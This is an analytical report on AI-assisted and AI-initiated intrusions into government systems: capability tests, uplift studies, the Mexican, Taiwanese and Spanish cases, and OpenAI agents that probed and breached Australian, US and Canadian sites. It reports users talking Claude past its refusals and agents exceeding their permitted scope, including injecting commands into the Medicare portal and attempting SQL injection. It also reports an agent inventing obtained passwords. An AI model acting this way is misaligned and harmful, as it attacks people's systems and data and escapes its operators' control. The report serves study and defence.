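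Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products instead of a simulated company. Its FrontierCyber test sets goals on current hardware and software without planting any faults, so a model may have to discover a previously unknown vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The largest gain was on the easy challenges, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

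Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model, but the two organisations set different tasks. AISI's Zero Energy follows many good defensive practices, but it is a small network that AISI built in five months. Irregular's challenges use products that large companies have been repairing for years. Most public web services are probably easier targets than either.

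### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that AISI's result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. Irregular did test evasion, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% compared with its predecessor's 51%, although it had improved on every other measure. The NCSC also finds that AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be quieter.

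How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone is monitoring the network for intruders. British departments scored poorly on such monitoring, even for their most important systems. A network without active defenders may be a fair model of many public bodies, though not of a bank.

Testers also choose the target for the agent. In the study by Wiz and Irregular, the agents did much worse when they had to pick targets and set priorities themselves. That is a weakness for an intruder with a large network to explore or a limited budget. It matters less to someone searching for simple exposures at $2 a site, because they can try every site on a list instead of choosing among them.

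AISI's latest test also provides little evidence about how an intruder gets in from outside. A setup mistake gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started as if they already had a foothold, though without any passwords. For a government web service, getting in from the internet is often the entire difficulty. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately in the next version. It regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test demands.

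Finally, AISI switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse to help with hacking. Those safeguards have become stricter. OpenAI reports that in a test of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets about one request in twelve through. A person who tried eight times would have a 51% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but they aren't, since a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a similar one. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk and applies stricter limits to them, so a user who keeps trying may lose the account.

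Strict refusals also obstruct people trying to protect systems. Many defenders complained about them, and OpenAI gave those it had vetted a less restricted model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Intruders can avoid the safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor how the model is used or close an intruder's account. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by mid-2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. For models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

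Safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders some extra months. If the gap between open and closed models stays the same, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, will become available to download between March and June 2027. The NCSC already attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to closed ones.

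### Help for novices and speed for experts

An AI agent can lower the skill needed to break in by letting a beginner do what used to take an expert. It can also let experts work much faster, so the same number of intruders can carry out more intrusions. Testing a model on its own can't show which effect is larger, so researchers have compared people working with and without AI.

The largest controlled trial took place between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned it from RAND, an American research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants, from novices to people with technical training, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half of them could use leading AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

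Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The researchers found that most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the harder attacks, nearly everyone failed with or without AI, so no difference could appear.

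The novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, but did not help equally at every later step. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to ask at least three more times.

The trial came just before agents became much more capable. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (June 2026) compared agents with people and reached a different conclusion. They found that the AI of April 2026 made these abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to users without special expertise.

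The difference makes sense, because a novice advised by a chatbot still has to understand the advice, carry it out and work out what went wrong, while an agent does those steps itself. But the follow-up compared agents' performance with people's, which is weaker evidence about novices than a new randomised trial would be.

A second controlled study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recruited 40 people who already had some skill and paired them by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair could use an agent and the other could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours to examine an identical practice network, and experts scored the findings by severity. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

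| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with an agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses demonstrated | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions against targets outside the permitted area, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent found more and scored higher. The agent helped people in the middle of the field most. The median number of findings was 14 with the agent and 2 without it, though the best performer worked without AI. All of the 40 participants got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network, so none was a complete beginner in practice. The study therefore shows that a moderately skilled tester can produce much more with an agent, but not what a novice could do.

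The agent working alone found more than the average person working with an agent, but it never reached the internal network. A later or larger model might have reached it. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it seldom refused this kind of work, and a single run is weak evidence. AISI's tests of the Astra models suggest that whether an agent needs a human partner depends heavily on the model.

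Results from hacking competitions suggest that AI agents help experts more than novices. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a three-day event run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams did not. The teams with AI completed a larger share of the 36 challenges. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained considerably, but less skilled ones had weaker results.

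According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams at another Hack The Box competition in 2026 used agents, but the best human team still solved more challenges than the best AI team. Teams at these events chose whether to use AI, so if stronger teams are more willing to try new tools, their results will make the tools look better than they are. Hack The Box also sells training, so it has an interest in finding that human skill still matters.

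These results conflict less than they seem to. A weak team may not notice when an agent is pursuing the wrong idea, and so may lose the benefit of using one on hard problems. On easy problems the agent may need no correction, and the faults that expose public databases are often easy to exploit. So far, the controlled evidence that agents make experts faster is stronger than the evidence that they make novices capable, but the best evidence on novices comes from models that are now more than a year old.

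Yu and colleagues also found that 15 of the 20 people with an agent strayed outside the targets they had permission to test at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI. Four people made 87% of the 505 out-of-bounds attempts, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers excluded those four and their partners. In a separate survey of people with penetration testing experience, 43% of those who mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan the steps named straying beyond the agreed limits as one of their most common problems, compared with 6% of those who used it only for small pieces of work. Outside a practice network, the owner of an extra target would not have agreed to a test, so each of those actions could have been an attempted intrusion that the user never asked for.

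## Intrusions into governments by people using AI

In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that a criminal had used its AI to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, and to extort money from them. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of the model that can write and run commands on a computer. The tool helped break into networks, chose which files to take and suggested how much to demand based on the victims' financial records. Extortion of this kind doesn't depend on AI, as a gang attacked the British Library in 2023, before such agents existed.

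Three months later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state group. *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (Axios, 2025) reports that Claude automated 80–90% of the campaign. Claude mapped victims' internal systems, picked out valuable ones, and copied and summarised data. *The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions", into large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

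A state group could probably have broken into the same places without Claude. As Axios points out, China has kept access to much of America's critical infrastructure for years. Claude may mainly have saved the group staff time. Anthropic did not name the agencies, so outsiders could not ask them what they had lost. A case in Mexico soon afterwards is easier to examine, because the victims' names are public and outsiders found the intruder's records.

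### Nine Mexican public bodies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican public bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main account comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, which published a blog post on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit found the intruder's publicly accessible conversations with Claude while testing new ways to observe hackers online, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026).

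SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of the technical report, lists what Gambit believes the intruder took or reached:

| Public body | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, access to 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, thousands of employees' login details |
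| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owners' records |
| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 suppliers' bids |
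| State of Tamaulipas | Control of the system that manages staff accounts |
| Mexico City health department | Access to an email server |

The intruder also connected a program to the tax authority's live systems and built a tool that used the data to forge official tax certificates. Thomson Reuters adds that the intruder targeted the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signature, which would let a thief sign documents in someone else's name.

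### What the person did and what the AI did

The person began preparing in November, weeks before the first intrusion, by writing prompts and deciding which kinds of command Claude could run. The person then told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find faults. Claude objected when the instructions included hiding the evidence. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it replied, according to a transcript that Gambit gave to Bloomberg. The person stopped arguing and gave Claude a long written playbook. Claude was running commands on a live government server about 40 minutes after it first refused.

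Over 34 sessions, the person's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Claude revised one failing script eight times in seven minutes. By Gambit's count, Claude Code generated about 75% of the commands run on the victims' machines.

A custom program collected technical details from the tax authority's 305 servers and sent them through OpenAI's API to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told Bloomberg that the reports specified which internal systems the operator should attack next and which login details to use.

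The 75% figure measures how much of the work the AI carried out, not how much it decided. If a person chooses to steal from the tax authority and an agent then runs a thousand commands, the agent has taken 99.9% of the actions, but the person made the most important decision. Anthropic's figure of 80–90% for the Chinese campaign has the same weakness. The two percentages also measure different things, so they can't show which operator relied on AI more.

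A second security company, Trend Micro, describes in *Vibe Hacking* the intruder's conversations with the AI agent, which were on a server the intruder had left open. The intruder supervised the agent closely, using it mainly as an assistant and interrupting it whenever it went in the wrong direction. The agent often refused requests that named a government body as the target, but the intruder kept trying until it complied.

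The agent did make one important choice by itself, at the Monterrey water utility. Gambit had asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help analyse this part of the case, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers it in detail. The intruder had told Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected the office to the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment, recognised what it was and judged it a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the equipment.

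Nothing suggests that the person had planned to attack industrial equipment or knew much about it. This is the best evidence in the Mexican case that AI gave an intruder a new ability as well as speed. It also means that someone who breaks in for data may end up attacking a city's water controls because an agent flagged them as interesting.

### What the agencies and AI companies said

The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government said that only federal networks had been affected. Mexico's national digital agency did not comment on the breach, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*.

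These denials carry some weight, but a clean log is poor evidence when the intruder had deep access and was trying to leave no trace. In one case Claude reset a file's modification time, which made the change to the file harder to notice. Trend Micro also concluded from the conversations it found that the intruder had compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. This supports Gambit's account of the break-ins, but it is less useful for confirming how much data was taken, because both companies relied on records left by the same operator, and an agent may wrongly record that it has copied a database.

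Anthropic confirmed the misuse and banned the accounts. It said that the user had kept trying until the safeguards failed, although Claude still refused some requests afterwards. Anthropic's confirmation is probably the most reliable statement in the case, because the company could check its own records and the admission reflected badly on it.

OpenAI also banned accounts but said its tools had refused to comply, which is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports. Its models may have refused open requests for help with hacking but still processed the server data, because summarising a server's settings looks like an administrator's ordinary work. If so, the refusals did little to slow the intruder.

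### How much data the intruder took

In February Gambit put the theft at 150 gigabytes. Spread over 195 million taxpayer records, that comes to

150 × 10^9 ÷ (195 × 10^6) ≈ 770 bytes each,

or about 130 words of plain text. A record of that size has room for a name, an address and some numbers, but hardly for the "detailed tax records" that Gambit described. The April list adds some 220 million civil records. Perhaps the files were compressed, or the total grew after February, or Gambit counted records that the intruder could open but did not copy. For the electoral institute, Gambit does separate the two. It counts 13,800 records taken and estimates that tens of millions were within reach.

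The number of records also isn't the number of people in them. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, fewer than the number of taxpayer records, so the files must include companies, dead people or duplicates. A civil registry holds separate entries for a person's birth, marriage and death, so one person can have several records.

Accounts differ on other details. In March, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reported at least ten victims, including a financial institution. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, but SOCRadar describes a single operator. Engadget reports that Gambit suggested a possible link to a foreign government, but according to The Star, Gambit's researchers did not believe there was one.

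CovertSwarm, another security company, criticised Gambit's wording as imprecise marketing language. CovertSwarm thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had found working passwords on the open internet, and more plausible that the intruder already had them or that Claude made educated guesses that happened to work. The distinction matters because guessing succeeds only where passwords are weak and the system allows many attempts, and the victims could have fixed both weaknesses.

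### Whether the Mexican intruder needed AI

The intruder exploited familiar weaknesses: unpatched published vulnerabilities, systems their suppliers no longer supported, reused passwords, and networks with few internal barriers. Gambit counted 20 exploits, each written for a known vulnerability. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the water utility intrusion, most of them scripts written by AI, and found no new techniques.

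At about the same time, people were stealing data from Mexican public bodies without any reported help from AI. After a separate leak became public early in 2026, the digital agency acknowledged that some of the access was gained with valid usernames and passwords, according to TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México*. Some of the systems were more than 20 years old. A private firm put that leak at 2.3 terabytes, about fifteen times Gambit's figure, and said it affected up to 36.5 million people. The authorities did not confirm the claim and denied any new leak of sensitive data, according to Particle.news's *Mexico’s Digital Agency Says No New Federal Data Leak After ‘Chronus’ Claims*.

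A competent intruder could therefore have got into some of the nine bodies without AI, but getting into all nine alone in about seven weeks would have been much harder. If studying a server's details and writing a report took half an hour, the 2,597 reports would have taken one person about 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. In practice, a person working by hand would have looked at a few promising servers and missed whatever the others held.

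The operator probably had some experience, given the preparation and corrections that Trend Micro observed. But the operator also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems, and its answers kept the operation going. AI seems to have let a moderately skilled person do roughly the work of a small team, which fits the experiments on practice networks better than a complete novice breaking into a tax authority would.

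AI did not help intruders everywhere. The intruder at the Monterrey utility took some procurement files but failed to move further into its network. SOCRadar credits better patching, maintenance and password habits. Trend Micro also saw attacks fail at well-secured organisations, where the agent could not move from one machine to another.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed intrusions in 2026 that affected a transport organisation, federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. In April the attackers repeatedly failed to copy sensitive files from a machine they had entered, and succeeded only after a series of numbered, corrected scripts. Unit 42 believes that AI wrote the corrections. The numbering is weak evidence of that, since human programmers also number their attempts, but a server used in the campaign also ran a chat interface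 for language models.

If Unit 42 is right that the attackers could not proceed without AI, this group depended on it more than the earlier intruder did. Eventus Security's *Operation Escaneo Targets Mexican Government and Financial Institutions* attributes the campaign, with medium confidence, to a group called MexicanMafia. Nobody has shown that MexicanMafia was behind the intrusions Gambit described.

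### The attack on Taiwan

On 12 August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported what researchers at Dream, an Israeli security company, called the first end-to-end autonomous cyberattack on a government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026), up to eight AI agents worked at once over four days in early July. They mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one route failed, they tried others. The attackers then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some government suppliers.

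Dream found the evidence in an online archive of 1,395 files. Somebody had built the tool from two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. The amount of stolen data, including 2,500 personnel records, was small compared with the amount stolen in Mexico. For other governments, the theft is less worrying than the availability of the two programs, which anybody with some technical knowledge can download.

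Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but not the claim that it was fully autonomous. It said the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month* (2026). The ministry also said it had fully investigated the attack and that the affected bodies had finished dealing with it. Its monitoring staff had noticed unusual activity in July, before Dream published anything, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). That headline describes full autonomy as confirmed, which the ministry did not do. Many of the security professionals quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems* also did not call the attack fully autonomous.

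Dream and the ministry may have been looking at different parts of the same operation. Dream had the tool's files, which would record what the agents did but not necessarily what a person did by hand elsewhere. The ministry could examine the systems under attack, but a server receives much the same request whether a person or a program composed it. The agents may well have run unattended for long stretches of those four days. A person still had to build the tool and choose Taiwan as its target, so "autonomous" describes only how the attack was carried out.

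There is little public evidence that China was behind the attack. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the *Financial Times* as referring to "suspected Chinese hackers". The ministry said the attack showed clear signs of an overseas source, but did not mention China. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (Liu) reports that neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm where it came from. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The suspicion is reasonable because China has an obvious motive and a long record of cyber operations against Taiwan, but those reasons would apply to almost any attack on the island.

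Whether the attackers needed AI depends on who they were. A Chinese state group could almost certainly have taken a few thousand personnel records without it. Eight agents working in parallel could have let a small group without a state's resources try to break into 21 systems instead of two or three.

### Spain's first reported case

On 14 September 2026, Francisco Pérez Bes, president of Spain's data protection agency, announced the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent scanned "generic files", which enabled it to log in. It then searched the application for vulnerabilities and used what it found to change personal data and open invoices.

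The agency did not name the victim, so the case can't count as an intrusion into a government. Public bodies accounted for 20% of the 2,765 breaches reported to the agency in 2025, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* (2026). On that basis alone, the odds are about four to one that the victim was private. The invoices don't show whether it was, because public bodies handle invoices too.

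Pérez Bes described the agent as a tool for linking the stages of an attack, which suggests that somebody directed it, unlike the agents that have attempted intrusions nobody ordered. The announcement gives no details of how closely the person supervised the agent, so it is impossible to judge whether the person could have managed without it. Both steps, getting in with a login and then exploiting a fault in the application, are routine for a skilled intruder.

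Spain's account is a useful comparison because it comes from a regulator with no security product to sell. But the regulator had not yet investigated and was relying on the victim's report. Its claim that the case was the "first" is also weak, because it means only that no victim had previously told the regulator that an AI agent was involved, and most victims would have no way of knowing.

### How far to trust these accounts

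Almost everyone who has described these intrusions has an interest in how they are perceived. Gambit and Dream sell protection against attacks like the ones they announced. Gambit's chief executive, Alon Gromakov, told Bloomberg that AI was changing "all the game rules we have ever known". SOCRadar follows its summary with a pitch for its products. Anthropic has reason to show that it catches misuse, and a story about its model doing 90% of a spy agency's work also advertises the model. The Mexican agencies, by contrast, had an incentive to find that nothing had happened.

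Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards failed. Dragos warned that public discussion had amplified fear and hype, and said it had not seen AI systems take over or disrupt industrial equipment by themselves. Trend Micro acknowledged that agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations". Dragos and Trend Micro are still not wholly disinterested, since both sell the ordinary defences they go on to recommend. But their remarks match the physical evidence, since the scripts were full of old techniques and the water utility withstood the attack.

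All four cases came to light because the intruders left their own records exposed. Gambit found publicly available conversations, Trend Micro found an open server, Dream found an archive online, and Unit 42 found an exposed chat interface. Unit 42 takes this as a sign that less skilled people are using AI. That may be true, but cases found this way would not include a careful expert who used AI and locked the server.

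Investigators also tend to label an intrusion as AI-assisted only if they recover the attacker's conversations with the AI, the agent's files or similar evidence. Without that evidence, the same intrusion looks like the work of a fast and tireless person. The published cases are therefore a minimum count and can't be used to reliably estimate how common AI-assisted intrusions are.

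## Agents that tried to break in while looking up statistics

The intruders in Mexico and Taiwan deliberately used AI to take government data. In May and June 2026, AI agents tried to break into public websites even though, on the available evidence, nobody had asked them to. An unintended intrusion is an actual or attempted intrusion by an agent whose operator did not ask for it.

An intrusion is "unintended" if the operator did not want it, even though the agent may have made each request as a step towards its goal. The term excludes the attack on the Monterrey water utility's industrial equipment, because a person had ordered the break-in that led to it.

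In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that former American officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions into government systems. Several such intrusions had already happened by then, but the public did not hear of them until September.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Medicare portal case the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. Claude had run commands on Mexican government servers months earlier, so the claim holds only for agents that nobody had told to break in.

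### What the agent did on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team had an internal model search the internet for information on public spending on medicines, according to Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Information Age reported that this agent lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese assumed OpenAI wanted the figures for a commercial reason. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the incident occurred during "internal training and evaluation", so the question may have been an exercise, and OpenAI may have had no use for the answer.

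The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency that publishes health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California.

The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but Albanese did not specify what the blocks were. This matters because a message that a report is unavailable is much weaker evidence of restricted access than a refusal to show a protected file.

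The agent then got in through the public report form by sending instructions that the server carried out. This fits injection, but the agent controlled more than a single database query, because it could also list files and read the server's settings.

Albanese said the agent had written "files" to an internal server, whereas OpenAI's notice mentions only one small test file. Albanese may have been speaking loosely, or Services Australia may have found something that OpenAI had not. He said investigators were looking into it.

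The test file is the clearest sign that the agent had moved from researching medicines to finding out what it could do on the server, because looking up what a country spends on medicines doesn't require writing a file there. Penetration testers often create a harmless file to prove that they control a machine. The agent may have been doing the same, or it may have needed to check that its instructions were working.

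Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That is a fair description of the harm to patients. He said the agent had reached only aggregated medical statistics, not any individual's data, and that the information had since become public, according to ABC News.

Marles also said the system had not been compromised in any way. This is hard to accept if he meant the portal, since a server that carries out a stranger's instructions is compromised in the ordinary sense. The government also closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. If he meant Medicare's systems as a whole, his statement is consistent with Albanese's narrower one that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of Services Australia's network.

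### Other Australian sites

Albanese said in September that investigators were still establishing which other government systems the incident had affected. Smalley and Greig (2026) write in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the breaches "impacted" two state bodies, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. "Impacted" could mean anything from heavy traffic to a successful intrusion. OpenAI's apology refers to unauthorised access to "websites", plural, so the Medicare portal was probably not the only one. But this is not enough evidence to describe either state case as a break-in like the one at the portal.

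OpenAI treated the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare as a fourth, less serious incident. It told the public that this activity "seemed consistent with public access" and did not meet its criterion for disclosure.

Researchers at Transluce, an American non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found that agents had probed the institute's data dashboards for vulnerabilities on 20 and 21 June (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The agents made only a few probes, and the researchers saw no sign that any had worked. The dashboards run on Tableau, the software that exposed firearms permit holders in California, so an agent that got further might have found more than the charts displayed.

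OpenAI and Transluce may both be right. If an agent sends a hostile request and it fails, all the data the agent ends up with is public. The incident then looks like public access if judged by what the agent obtained, but like an attempted intrusion if judged by what it sent.

The probes that Transluce found came after the break-in at the Medicare portal, but Information Age describes a failed attempt on the institute before the break-in. The gap is more than a day, which is too long to be a time zone difference. Agents therefore seem to have targeted the institute on at least two occasions, possibly for different tasks. The probes on 20 and 21 June are not evidence of how the earlier agent got into Medicare's server.

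### The attempts in the United States and Canada

The largest case in Transluce's records involves the US Department of Education's website on civil rights in schools. Cable, Chiu and colleagues counted more than 200,000 requests to it on 17 June, the day before the Medicare intrusion (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). One was a failed SQL injection attempt. ABC News reported that the department found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases (*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

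The site lets visitors look up figures for one state at a time. In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, the agents sent a series of odd values where the state should go. Some matched no real state, one was empty, and others named two states at once. Cable and colleagues do not claim to know why. The agents were plausibly looking for a way to get several states' figures at once, which a programmer might also try without meaning any harm. With the injection attempt, the agents went further and tried to make the database ignore the site's filter.

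If the request had worked as written, it would probably have returned figures that anyone could already look up one state at a time. But a successful injection would also have revealed a serious fault, and an agent that exploited it further might have reached other data. The Medicare agent did explore further after gaining access.

Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, on 28 May and 9 June. The requests concerned Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of them (1.4%) contained attacks, which apparently failed.

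Two more attempts affected sites outside national government, one on the digital library of the University of New Mexico, a public university, and the other on Data USA, which presents American public statistics.

| Dates in 2026 | Site | Hostile activity in the records | Transluce's view of a link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico digital library | A small number of probes, of several kinds | No direct link |
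| 28 May | Data USA | A small number of probes | Direct link |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | 13 of 899 requests | Similar methods, but no confident attribution |
| 17 June | US Department of Education | One injection attempt among more than 200,000 requests | The agents appear to be OpenAI's |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | A small number of probes | Direct link |

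Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. The agents used some sites in ways their owners had not intended and sometimes broke written usage policies. The researchers found no case in these American and Canadian records of an agent obtaining non-public information, so most of this activity was scraping, even where it was unwelcome.

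### Census and SEC data

Reports that OpenAI's agents "accessed" data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, originated with a disclosure by OpenAI. On 25 September, the company said its models had accessed publicly available information on two SEC websites, as well as Census Bureau data, according to ABC News. It said it had found no use of SEC login details, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to the SEC's data or systems, and no evidence of a vulnerability.

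Smalley and Greig write that the agents copied the SEC data "without authorization from trainers", meaning that OpenAI had not permitted it. An employee who reads a public website against her manager's wishes breaks a workplace rule but does not hack the website. By OpenAI's account, the SEC and Census cases were therefore not intrusions, intended or not, and headlines that list them beside the attempt to break into the Education Department make the three cases sound more alike than they were.

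OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it has an obvious interest in playing down what happened. But its denials are specific, and the SEC could contradict them if its own logs showed otherwise. OpenAI also said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents opened government pages because they are authoritative sources.

### How the researchers identified the agents

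The agents passed many of their requests through free public web services that fetch pages for users. Some of these services publish what they fetch, which allowed outsiders to study the requests. The records contain the time and content of each request, and sometimes the site's reply, but they don't identify who made the request, so Cable and colleagues had to infer that from other clues.

The best clue to the purpose of the Education Department requests is that they match a question in DeepSearchQA, a collection Google made to test how well agents search the web. The question is which of four southern states had the most full-time school counsellors in 2017–18 per student reported as a victim of racial harassment or bullying. Requests in the records specified that school year, those four states and the number of victims of race-based bullying. A person could have been researching the same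 subject, but is unlikely to have made 200,000 requests.

Answering the question takes as few as eight figures, two for each state. If all the requests served that one question, the agents sent about 25,000 for every figure they needed, far more than a sensible researcher would. But developers often have a model attempt the same question many times in training, so the total may combine thousands of separate attempts, each with a more reasonable number of requests.

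The match also means that the people who wrote the test already had the number, since marking the replies requires a reference answer. The agents were apparently trying to get past a government site's controls to find that same number.

More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with a common abbreviation of OpenAI's name. Anyone can add a tag to a request, so this doesn't prove that the requests came from OpenAI, but a forger would have had little reason to plant one in June, months before researchers went looking. Cable and colleagues found that 99.6% of the tagged requests specified some combination of year, measure and state, which they take as a sign that the senders were working on the DeepSearchQA question. The particular year, measure and states requested are stronger evidence than that percentage, because almost anyone looking up a state's figures on the site would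 have to specify all three.

For Data USA and the Australian institute, the link rests on a comparison with a large group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. The targets, methods and dates matched, and activity in the public records collapsed on the same day as that group's.

Cable and colleagues declined to attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI with confidence, although the methods and dates were similar there too. This caution was right, because similar methods are a poor way to identify a developer. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report from 14 October 2026 about models from three other companies: MiniMax, xAI (which makes Grok) and the Chinese developer of the GLM models. While taking public benchmark tests, these models tried to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The report did not establish that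 any of them succeeded.

Getting around a bot check is less serious than injection, and a single volunteer's report deserves less weight than OpenAI's admission about its own models. The volunteer's report is still the best evidence that the problem at government sites isn't confined to one company. Smalley and Greig also note that Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three unnamed organisations.

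A case from October involved the privately run website of Epoch AI, a research group. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data. The agents were taking part in an outside evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Such tests sometimes deliberately put models under pressure, so this case may be a poor guide to how agents behave when simply looking something up.

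### Why a refusal can become an obstacle

A common explanation is that training rewards a model for finding the answer and so teaches it to treat a refusal as an obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader for a research question checks only the final answer, an agent gets full marks whether it reads the figure on an open page or works around a block to get it. An agent that stops at the block and reports that the figure is unavailable gets nothing.

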